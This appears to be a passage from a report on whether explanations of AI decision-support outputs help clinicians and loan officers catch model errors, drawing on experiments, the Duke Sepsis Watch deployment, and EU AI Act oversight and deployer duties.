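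Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table shows how this changed when they saw a model's predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

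With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps may have helped a little or not at all. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. This is good evidence that clinicians cannot rely on heat maps of this kind to protect patients from a biased model.

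In one of the cases, which the University of Michigan published, the patient did not have pneumonia and the heat map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

Even without an explanation, advice can strongly influence experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, believing that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. An explanation meant to expose mistakes has to overcome this tendency to follow the suggested answer.

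### What other experiments found about accuracy

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 health professionals making decisions with AI. Thirteen measured whether explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six, including the *JAMA* study, and got worse in two. This count gives small and large effects equal weight, and some of the six studies that found no change may have been too small to detect a benefit. Still, a hospital cannot assume that showing clinicians a model's reasons will improve their decisions.

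Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report one of the more encouraging results in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They asked 76 dermatologists to decide whether each of 16 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnosis. Later, they assessed the same images with both the diagnosis and an explanation that described the features behind it in medical terms and marked where they were.

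With explanations, the dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, or less than half an additional correct image each. Thirty-four did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. They always saw the images without explanations first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them a second time.

Heat maps added even less in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map too. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map. The increase from the heat map was not statistically significant.

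Explanations can also improve accuracy without changing trust. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied 223 doctors. Those in internal and emergency medicine made more accurate diagnoses when marks on the X-ray explained the advice, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Radiologists did not clearly benefit. The marks had little or no effect on either group's trust in the advice or confidence in their own diagnoses.

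The title of that study specifies "correct" advice, which matters when reading any positive result. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, but it tested only cases where the advice was right. In the pneumonia example, such a study would show the doctor following 95 per cent of right answers instead of 90 per cent, but it would miss the four extra wrong answers the doctor had started to accept.

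Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate overall than those who did not, but overruled the model's mistakes less often. This can happen when a model is right so often that the benefit of following more of its good advice outweighs the harm of accepting more of its errors. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would be wrong to conclude that its radiologists had become better at checking the model.

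### Whether explanations increase trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies of clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two. The reviewers treat one of the three as inconclusive in their discussion.

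These studies are weak evidence. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, one involved only two doctors, and another did not report how many clinicians took part. The largest surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results easier to explain were also more willing to trust and use it. This correlation may exist only because doctors who already like AI give it higher ratings on every question.

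The search for this review ended in March 2023, but Jackson and colleagues found similarly mixed results in a later set of studies. Ten of them measured trust or related attitudes. Explanations increased trust or these attitudes in four studies, decreased them in three and had no effect in three. In two of the three studies that found a decrease, the explanations accompanied wrong advice. Clinicians should trust wrong advice less, so a hospital that judged explanations only by whether they increased trust would wrongly count these two decreases as failures.

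Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not match how they use it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. The AI's suggested doses strongly influenced what the doctors prescribed, but explaining the suggestions with a simple list of important inputs did not increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. The experiment did not establish whether the final doses were better.

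### Why explanations often fail to expose mistakes

One proposed cause is that people see a model as more reliable when it gives reasons, whatever those reasons are. In a study reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. Bergomi and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

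The order of predictions in their own experiment may also have encouraged such trust. Each clinician saw five correct predictions before any incorrect ones, and the clinicians went on to accept most of the wrong predictions. The researchers chose this order so that early mistakes would not put people off, but it also gave them early reason to trust the model. A hospital could encourage the same trust by accident if it introduced a tool on easy cases.

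In the intensive care experiment, doctors gave no more weight to advice with an explanation than to advice without one, which the appearance of competence cannot explain. The suggested dose may already have been persuasive enough, or doctors may have paid little attention to the explanation.

Another cause is that clinicians do not check explanations, often because checking takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with 16 doctors and pharmacists about prescribing cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations out of lack of interest, or because they delayed the decision, were too complex or seemed redundant. Others misunderstood the explanations, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and sees that the model predicts it too may glance at the heat map, see some colour over the lungs and check no further.

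*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that seem highly reassuring. But relying on a model can also help people under time pressure. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which a time limit made participants' diagnoses less accurate, but with AI advice they did as well as people without the limit. The risk is that hurried clinicians will also follow a good model when it is wrong.

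Some explanations give no sign of a mistake. The heat map for a wrong diagnosis can look just like the map for a right one, and a sepsis alert may list a fast heartbeat whether the cause is infection or pain.

The *JAMA* experiment is more troubling because some of its heat maps did contain a clue that the model was wrong. A clinician who saw that the model was relying on bone should have doubted its diagnosis of pneumonia. According to Malcom and Smith, Jabbour said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A clinician who knows that heat maps are blurry could easily assume that this one had missed the lungs slightly. Even a clinician who notices the problem must still make the diagnosis without the model's help, and clinicians often got these hard cases wrong without AI.

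### Explanations that do help

The melanoma system may have done better because its developers trained it on explanations that dermatologists had written. It justified its diagnoses with the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles, and marked where each feature was. A dermatologist could look there and see whether the feature was present, which is much easier than working out what a patch of colour means.

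*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. It counted a decision as correct if the clinician accepted a right recommendation or rejected a wrong one, as in the pneumonia example. Clinicians did better overall with explanations than without them. This is stronger evidence of appropriate reliance than a rise in trust or agreement, although the overall score can improve even if clinicians make more errors on the wrong recommendations.

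The kind of explanation also matters. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that compared explanations of one patient's result with explanations of the whole model. Explaining the individual result improved performance in one study and increased agreement with the AI in the other. In the study of 41 practitioners, participants found counterfactuals and comparisons with similar patients easier to understand than other kinds of explanation, but did not think they made the system more technically competent.

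In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used three kinds of explanation from a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. The first let them spot mistakes in the individual lesions the system had identified, but did not explain how it had combined the lesions into an overall stage. The second followed clinical reasoning closely and gained the most trust, but took more mental effort. The radiologists disliked the third, which used abstract pictures, but it lowered their confidence when they detected errors in the system's overall decision-making. Explanations should lower confidence in such cases, and a satisfaction survey would have missed this effect.

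Stating how certain the model is may also help, but not reliably. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, showing the model's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the model was highly certain. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the model was uncertain. An expert who knows a recommendation is doubtful can use the explanation to look for the problem, but a junior doctor may not know what to look for.

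Studies should also test whether people use the content of an explanation at all. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), doctors made each dosing decision first without AI, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers made nonsense explanations by shuffling the inputs and their contributions, without telling the doctors. If doctors do equally well with real and nonsense explanations, any benefit must come from something other than the content, such as a second chance to think.

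### How far the results apply to lending

None of these experiments involved loan officers. Some of the same problems probably arise in banks, because loan officers also see a score with a short list of factors, and may take a tidy list as a sign that the model is reliable. But lending differs from medicine in ways that could change how well explanations work.

A doctor can check a model's explanation by examining the patient again or ordering another test. A loan officer who has only the application form has much the same information as the model, so there is less to check the explanation against. Business lending may be closer to medicine, since underwriters told Kim and colleagues that they add their own knowledge of the business.

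Loan officers also have less chance to learn when to trust a model, because the bank never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. The bank therefore cannot calculate how often its staff accept the model's wrong refusals, which it needs to know to measure appropriate reliance.

Explanations can also change which mistakes a professional corrects without changing how many. Suppose a credit model makes 20 mistakes in 100 applications, approving ten people who will default and refusing ten who would have repaid. Without explanations, a loan officer corrects four mistakes of each kind. With explanations, the officer becomes more cautious and corrects seven of the wrong approvals but only one of the wrong refusals. The officer corrects eight mistakes in both cases, so accuracy is the same. But with explanations the bank makes three bad loans instead of six, and refuses nine reliable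 borrowers instead of six. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect, even though the explanations helped the bank and harmed applicants who would have repaid.

### What experiments can show about real work

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Most of the others used surveys or simulations, and in 12 of them the researchers invented the AI's advice. Only three studies recruited nurses, so there is little evidence about people like the emergency nurse who receives a sepsis alert.

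Written cases, or vignettes, let researchers give every participant the same patients and decide when the advice will be wrong, without harming anyone. This makes them a good way to compare two explanations under equal conditions. They are much less reliable for predicting how many mistakes clinicians will make at work.

Vignette studies may exaggerate over-reliance, because participants can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. They may also exaggerate the benefits of explanations, because participants have volunteered and the researchers put the explanation in front of them, whereas on a ward it might be several clicks away.

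In practice, clinicians may have the opposite problem. Jackson and colleagues cite two real deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, so the AI did not change patients' outcomes. Explanations that increased agreement could have helped there, if the recommendations were good.

Experience with a model also changes how people use it. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) notes that trust tends to drop quickly after a system makes mistakes and is hard to restore. At the San Diego hospitals, only about one in five sepsis alerts was likely to be correct, so nurses there might learn to doubt even the correct ones. Almost no experiment could detect such a change. Only one of the 45 studies looked at how decisions with AI changed over time, and none told participants how well they were doing.

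Some experiments use members of the public because they are easier to recruit than clinicians. One study in the imaging review randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer, reported better understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another kind of heat map. Such participants are reasonable stand-ins for patients and borrowers, who also have to understand explanations without training. Their responses can show whether an explanation is readable, but not whether a radiologist would use it to catch a mistake.

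## The time, training and help that interpretation takes

In most experiments on AI advice, the participant's only job is to judge the case on the screen. Nurses and loan officers have to fit that judgement around other work, and often have to justify it to a doctor or customer. One of the best-documented examples is Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched in its emergency department in November 2018. Madeleine Clare Elish, an independently funded anthropologist, studied how staff worked with it.

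Every hour, a neural network estimates how likely each adult patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app shows high-risk patients on red cards and those who already meet the criteria on black ones. It displays the risk level and some clinical information, but no explanation of the model's estimate. Nurses on the rapid response team, who care for patients all over the hospital, monitor the app and phone an emergency doctor about every red or black card. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then tracks whether staff complete the treatment.

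### What the nurses at Duke did

The developers of Duke's sepsis model chose not to explain its scores. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) argue that doctors already rely on blood tests without knowing exactly how they work, and that the standard treatment for sepsis is the same whatever its cause. They conclude that a clinical decision has to be explainable but a model's output does not, and that getting from an output to a decision takes "significant labor". Nurses did much of this work at Duke.

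Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse described a typical call, in which the nurse would name the patient, mention the cough that had brought him in and the tests and antibiotics he had already had, and ask, "Are you thinking sepsis?" Nurses gave these details to show the doctor that they had looked into the case, and they opened the patient's full record before phoning to find them. The design team had not planned this step, but Sandhu and colleagues' later description of the workflow includes it as standard.

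Nurses could not tell from the record why the model had flagged someone. In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Duke nurse Dina Sarro described what happened when doctors asked: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call what the nurses did "repair work" because it mended the usual relations between staff, which the tool had disrupted. Nurses now phoned doctors, often strangers in another part of the hospital, to suggest that a patient might have sepsis, and they had to do it tactfully. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that urging a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue such work.

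The doctors complained too. One said every phone call was "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when it contained nothing new. If a doctor was busy resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait an hour or two to get through, which could use up half of the model's four-hour warning.

Another doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call about an hour later. Doctors order these tests when they suspect an infection, so this doctor learned little from the call. The doctor's guess about how the model worked was reasonable. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) confirms that the model's inputs included treatments and tests that staff may have ordered because they already suspected sepsis. The comparison with a blood test is weakest here, because a blood test's result does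 not depend on what the doctor already thinks. A faithful feature attribution might have let the nurse see, before phoning, that a score mostly reflected the doctor's own suspicion.

### How much of the work the hospital planned

Duke planned and staffed much of the work. A previous warning system had worn staff out with pop-ups, which appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86 per cent of them. The hospital therefore decided that a nurse should screen the new alerts before they reached a doctor. Two of the nurses helped to design the app, and clinical experts tried it during a three-month silent period before launch. A committee of hospital leaders met monthly to deal with problems that front-line staff raised. The hospital also created a full-time post for someone to work with the affected nurses, doctors and departments.

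However, the nurses made the calls alongside their existing duties. The person responsible for introducing the tool described the aim as a "minimally burdensome workflow", according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. The plan covered monitoring the app, phoning the doctor and tracking treatment. Nurses themselves added tasks that the plan left out, such as reading each record and working out how to approach doctors who had never heard of the tool.

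Most of this evidence comes from people connected with the project. Elish is a co-author of both papers by Sendak and colleagues, and four of the 15 people whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped to develop the tool. But the accounts include plenty of criticism. The project also had unusually strong support from hospital leaders, and nurses there still had to work out part of the job for themselves. Nurses at hospitals that simply switch on a vendor's score probably have to work out more.

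### How long the checks take

The time alerts take depends on their number and how long each check lasts. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Sepsis Watch identified an average of 14 patients a day who met the sepsis criteria and seven more at high risk. That makes 21 calls a day in a department with about 200 visits.

The Duke papers do not report how long a check takes, so the times below are illustrative. The shortest, five minutes, is the limit for a nurse's first assessment in a different sepsis programme, described in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* (2026). The table assumes that alerts are split equally between two 12-hour shifts.

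| Minutes per check | Time per day | Time per shift | Time per correct high-risk alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 53 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 3 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 15 | 5 hours 15 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |

The last column uses Sendak and colleagues' figure that one in five high-risk alerts was correct. If a check takes m minutes and a share p of alerts are correct, staff spend m/p minutes for each correct alert. With ten-minute checks, that is 50 minutes. Halving the number of false alarms for each correct alert, from four to two, would mean three checks instead of five and reduce the time to 30 minutes. Shortening the check to seven minutes would reduce it only to 35.

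At ten minutes each, the checks would take up about 15 per cent of one nurse's shift. That is manageable if the hospital allows for it, but a lot to add to a full workload. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out repeated attempts to reach a doctor and the hours of tracking treatment afterwards. If each call lasted two minutes, the department's doctors would also spend 42 minutes a day on the phone, spread over 21 interruptions.

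Radiologists usually have no nurse to screen the output for them. In a field study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion without giving a reason, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung cancer specialists made a habit of questioning each result and relating it to what they knew, which let them regularly use the AI's results in their final judgements.

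Questioning an AI tool's decisions can use up the time the tool was supposed to save. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day, the AI disagrees on 15 of them, and a second look takes four minutes per scan. That adds an hour to the day. A department that bought AI to get through more scans may not want its radiologists to spend that hour, even though the tool may be of little use without the second look.

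### Hospitals that give the work to specialists

Some hospitals have made checking alerts a separate job. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, tried a warning system for deteriorating patients in two hospitals and then extended it to 19 more. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* reports that Kaiser removed the warnings from front-line clinicians' screens. Nurses at a remote centre now receive the alerts, make a preliminary check of the patient's record and contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital. The system is meant to give hospital staff 12 hours' notice, which leaves time for the remote nurse's check.

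WellSpan, another US health system, first tried having on-site nurses respond to sepsis alerts. It later found that a remote team needed fewer than half as many staff, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. This is WellSpan's own assessment, but it is plausible because a remote nurse can cover several wards without walking between them.

Specialists can also catch errors that ward staff might miss. Bailey et al. (2020) studied two English hospitals that introduced the same algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. One hospital sent the results straight to the wards, and the other sent them to a team of specialist nurses. According to a summary of the study in *Organising new technologies*, these nurses had the expertise to spot wrong diagnoses, and without such checks many patients might die before a hospital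 noticed that the algorithm had failed.

These hospitals are clear exceptions to the claim that end-users interpret AI without support. At Kaiser Permanente, a ward nurse hears from a colleague who has already reviewed the record, so she doesn't have to interpret a score without context. The drawback is that the remote nurse cannot see the patient. At Duke, nurses were uneasy about judging high-risk patients whose records contained little information, and often waited for more to appear before phoning.

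### What training covers

Duke gave nurses much more training in Sepsis Watch than it gave doctors. The nurses had extensive in-person training, and project staff worked with them one-to-one during shifts in the first two weeks. The doctors heard about the tool at faculty meetings and by email. Both groups were shown the model's overall performance and examples of patients whose sepsis it had detected hours before they were diagnosed.

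The team also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for clinicians, in the style of a drug label. It warned them not to use the model in intensive care without further testing. It also stated that the model gave no rationale for high scores and, unusually, that clinicians were expected to put its output into context themselves, but it did not teach them how to do this.

Even after this training, nurses and doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they did not know enough to judge whether the model was valid. Some doctors did not realise that it made predictions. One nurse said that these doctors saw a stable patient and decided that no treatment was needed, when the alert was meant to make them act before the patient became unstable. A few minutes of good training might have corrected this misunderstanding, but a longer explanation of the score would not have.

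Several doctors wanted to see cases that they had missed and the model had caught, which would also be a kind of training. Staff at Duke seem to have learned partly from experience. Sendak and colleagues observed that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted their view over time.

The nurses in the 2026 sepsis programme trained for two weeks and had to score at least 85 per cent in a written test and pass a practical one. The course covered recognising and treating sepsis, responding to an alarm and communicating with other staff. It suited the technology because the alarm used test results, vital signs and doctors' orders in fixed rules that a nurse who knows the disease can check. The same course would be less helpful with a neural network, though it would still prepare the nurse to examine the patient.

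Training also has to suit people at different stages of their careers. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who used AI at work, including six doctors. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals they could quickly compare with their own judgement, while less experienced ones needed fuller reasons they could learn from. A radiologist complained that the software showed everyone the same thing. Another doctor had, as a trainee, found AI tools too opaque to learn from, and learned to use them only after developing her own judgement by other means.

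The Dutch banks and the San Diego hospitals that use COMPOSER also trained their staff, so training is possible, but these examples don't show that it is common.

### Bank staff who explain decisions they did not make

Five of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed worked in finance. Two were bankers, one was a loan officer, and two were bankers who also managed branches. All five used automated underwriting systems, which approve or refuse loans. The six doctors could overrule their software, but the bank staff mostly had to pass on the underwriting system's decision and answer for it. Lee and colleagues call workers in this position "explainers-of-record".

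One loan officer said of customers who had been refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." He recalled two friends in very similar situations who applied for loans. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. He regarded educating clients as part of his job, but the system gave him little more than "no" or "refer with caution".

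These workers needed explanations they could repeat to a customer. They wanted to know which factors led to the refusal and what the customer could change to get a different answer. The adverse action notice may not arrive until after the customer has left the branch.

The branch managers also thought the system had misjudged some customers who went bankrupt because of medical bills or natural disasters. The system gave the managers few ways to add this information or change the result. A banker may have to defend a refusal they doubt, which makes it harder to explain, even if the bank allows plenty of time.

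Five people are too few to show how common this is in banking. The researchers also did not interview customers or the executives who chose the systems, and they counted software that follows fixed rules as AI. Some of these underwriting systems may therefore have been easy to explain, and the bank or vendor may not have shown staff the rules. The result is the same for the banker facing the customer, but the bank could solve the problem of staff not seeing the rules without any explainability research.

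Time is a problem in banks too. One participant described investigators' deadlines to Evite and colleagues, and such deadlines could lead investigators to skim a model's explanations. In an invented example, an investigator has to clear 12 suspicious transactions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 40 minutes for each. If reading the explanation properly adds five minutes to each, the investigator will finish only ten or 11. Unless the bank lowers the target, the easiest solution is to skim.

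### Explanation as a job for the whole organisation

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that explaining AI takes teamwork. Management has to allow time for it during normal work, and staff need a shared understanding of when they can stop to look into a result and for how long. They also need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge the AI.

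His examples come from a car factory and a pump manufacturer that used software to predict when equipment would fail. At the pump company, an AI system flagged unusual sensor readings. Data analysts worked out which readings had caused the warning, and service technicians judged whether they indicated a fault or something rare but harmless. When the two groups understood a new kind of fault, they added a rule for it to a simpler program that could show the reasons for a warning, so staff didn't have to work out the same fault from scratch the next time.

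At the car factory, operators had to inspect the machinery after every warning, and many were false. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, but the operators objected that key users would not know the individual machines well enough. Hospitals that use remote nurses face a similar choice between specialists in the tool and local staff who know the patient.

Herrmann's account usefully describes what support could involve, but it does not measure whether giving people more time leads to better decisions. A hospital may also find it harder to copy the pump company, because a nurse with a possible sepsis case cannot wait for an analyst to investigate a strange reading, as technicians often can. A bank has more time, so a loan officer could in principle ask an analyst about a puzzling refusal before speaking to the customer.

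In *Beyond the black box in healthcare operations*, Brobbey, Bhosale and Ackom (2026) also treat explainability as an organisational capability. They argue that a hospital needs software that produces explanations, people who can interpret them and procedures for checking them. They reviewed 187 studies of explainable AI in healthcare and found only nine about running a hospital, such as managing beds or forecasting a ward's staffing needs. Three of the nine partly adapted their explanations to the person receiving them, five did not adapt them at all, and one did not report whether it had.

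## How responsibility comes to rest on the end-user

Vendors, institutions and regulators all have reasons to leave it to someone else to interpret AI decisions. The work ends up with a nurse or loan officer, who can pass it on only to the patient or customer. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each party can make a reasonable choice that leaves the next one with more to do.

### Why each party passes interpretation on

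A vendor that published exactly how its sepsis score worked would help competitors copy it. Schmude and colleagues' list of commercial limits on explainability includes technology companies' reluctance to disclose trade secrets and the rising cost of complying with AI regulation. Hospitals told California's attorney general that their own vendors were similarly reluctant to disclose trade secrets.

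Vendors can also use contracts to limit what they pay when something goes wrong. In a 2009 article in *JAMA*, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for medical records software. These clauses shifted liability to hospitals and clinicians, even those who had followed the vendor's instructions. The justification was that clinicians are "learned intermediaries" whose training lets them notice when software is wrong. But a neural network's error is much harder to notice than a program displaying the wrong blood test.

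The article predates most medical AI, so it can't show what today's contracts contain. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals to negotiate over who would pay for injuries involving AI. A large hospital network may get better terms this way, but a small clinic has less bargaining power.

A new EU directive will make it harder for European vendors to avoid liability. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If defective software injures a patient, the vendor cannot use a contract to escape liability to that patient. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone denied a loan because of a faulty model.

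Institutions may leave interpretation to end-users because they bought the AI tool to save labour. If a bank refused 300 loans a day and staff spent 20 minutes investigating each refusal, the work would take 100 hours a day and require more than 12 full-time staff. The bank would lose much of what it saved by automating the decisions. But this motive does not fit every case. Duke and the San Diego hospitals introduced their sepsis tools to treat patients sooner, and both tools gave nurses extra work.

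Explanations can also reveal an institution's secrets. Martens and colleagues point out that a bank discloses its income threshold if it tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan.

Rules and guidance rely on human decision-makers as a safeguard, presumably because regulators can require them for many kinds of AI without having to understand each model.

| Who passes the work on | Likely reason | What the evidence supports | What is inference |
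|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Protecting trade secrets and limiting liability | Hospitals report that vendors withhold information, and older contracts shifted liability to users | That such terms are common in current AI contracts |
| Institution | Saving labour and protecting its own methods | Some staff have to explain decisions without the details or time they need | That institutions withhold support in order to save money |
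| Regulator | Having a safeguard that suits many kinds of AI | Laws and guidance rely on human oversight | That regulators choose it because it is easier than examining models |

### What the EU AI Act requires of vendors

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" as an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law as the EU amended it in July 2026. A hospital that buys a sepsis score is therefore a deployer, but its nurses are not. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

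Credit scoring and many medical devices that use AI count as "high-risk", which brings stricter duties. Under Article 13, vendors must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Vendors must also supply instructions for use, which, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*, cover the system's purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. The hospital would get much of the information that US vendors had to provide as source attributes.

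However, the instructions have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A vendor whose sepsis score offers no explanations might argue that it has nothing to describe, although it would still have to make the system transparent enough to use properly. The law also requires the instructions to be written for the deployer, so a hospital could receive a clear warning that the score works poorly for cancer patients and leave it in a file that nurses never see.

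Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

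This is close to a definition of appropriate reliance. The vendor must either build in suitable measures or identify measures for the hospital or bank to introduce. But the vendor only has to enable these things "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not require anyone to test whether the overseers catch the system's mistakes.

The Act is stricter about some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act has no equivalent rule for a loan refusal or a diagnosis.

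In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the law for focusing on vendors, because over-reliance also depends on how and where people use a system. A vendor can warn a nurse not to trust every alert, but the hospital decides whether she has time to check them. They also doubt that the awareness requirement will be easy to enforce. If a loan officer accepts a wrong score, it is hard to prove whether the cause was automation bias, a lack of time or an honest judgement that the score was right.

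### What the Act requires of hospitals and banks

European law gives the institution duties of its own, so it is hard to argue that the law leaves everything to the end-user. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July amendments left this sentence unchanged. A hospital that switched on a sepsis score and left untrained nurses to interpret it would probably be breaking Article 26 once the article applies.

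The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that institutions must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on internal governance, but they must still assign trained and supported staff.

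The weak point is that the Act doesn't define "support", which could mean a specialist the nurse can phone or just a help page. Article 26 also lets the institution decide how to organise its own resources when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures. An inspector could easily check whether nurses attended a course, but would find it harder to judge whether 15 minutes per alert was enough.

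The support may also be minimal if the institution and the end-user are the same person. Under the Act, deployers include individuals who use AI professionally, so a doctor who runs a practice alone would have to provide their own training and support.

Article 4 is broader because it covers staff who use any AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, from interface, notes that even then the law did not define what level was sufficient, and the Commission did not prescribe a curriculum or an assessment.

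The European Commission wanted to remove the AI literacy duty from organisations altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Lawmakers kept a weaker version. Organisations must take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Lawmakers weakened the duty because the strict version did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

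Article 4 gives a loan officer a right to little more than a reasonable effort at training. Article 26 offers stronger protection by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the competence they need.

### Who will have to wait for these protections

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement. The high-risk duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 start later. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for creditworthiness assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

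Some staff may wait much longer, because a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could introduce a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without having to give its loan officers the support that Article 26 requires. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, which matters because many European hospitals are public.

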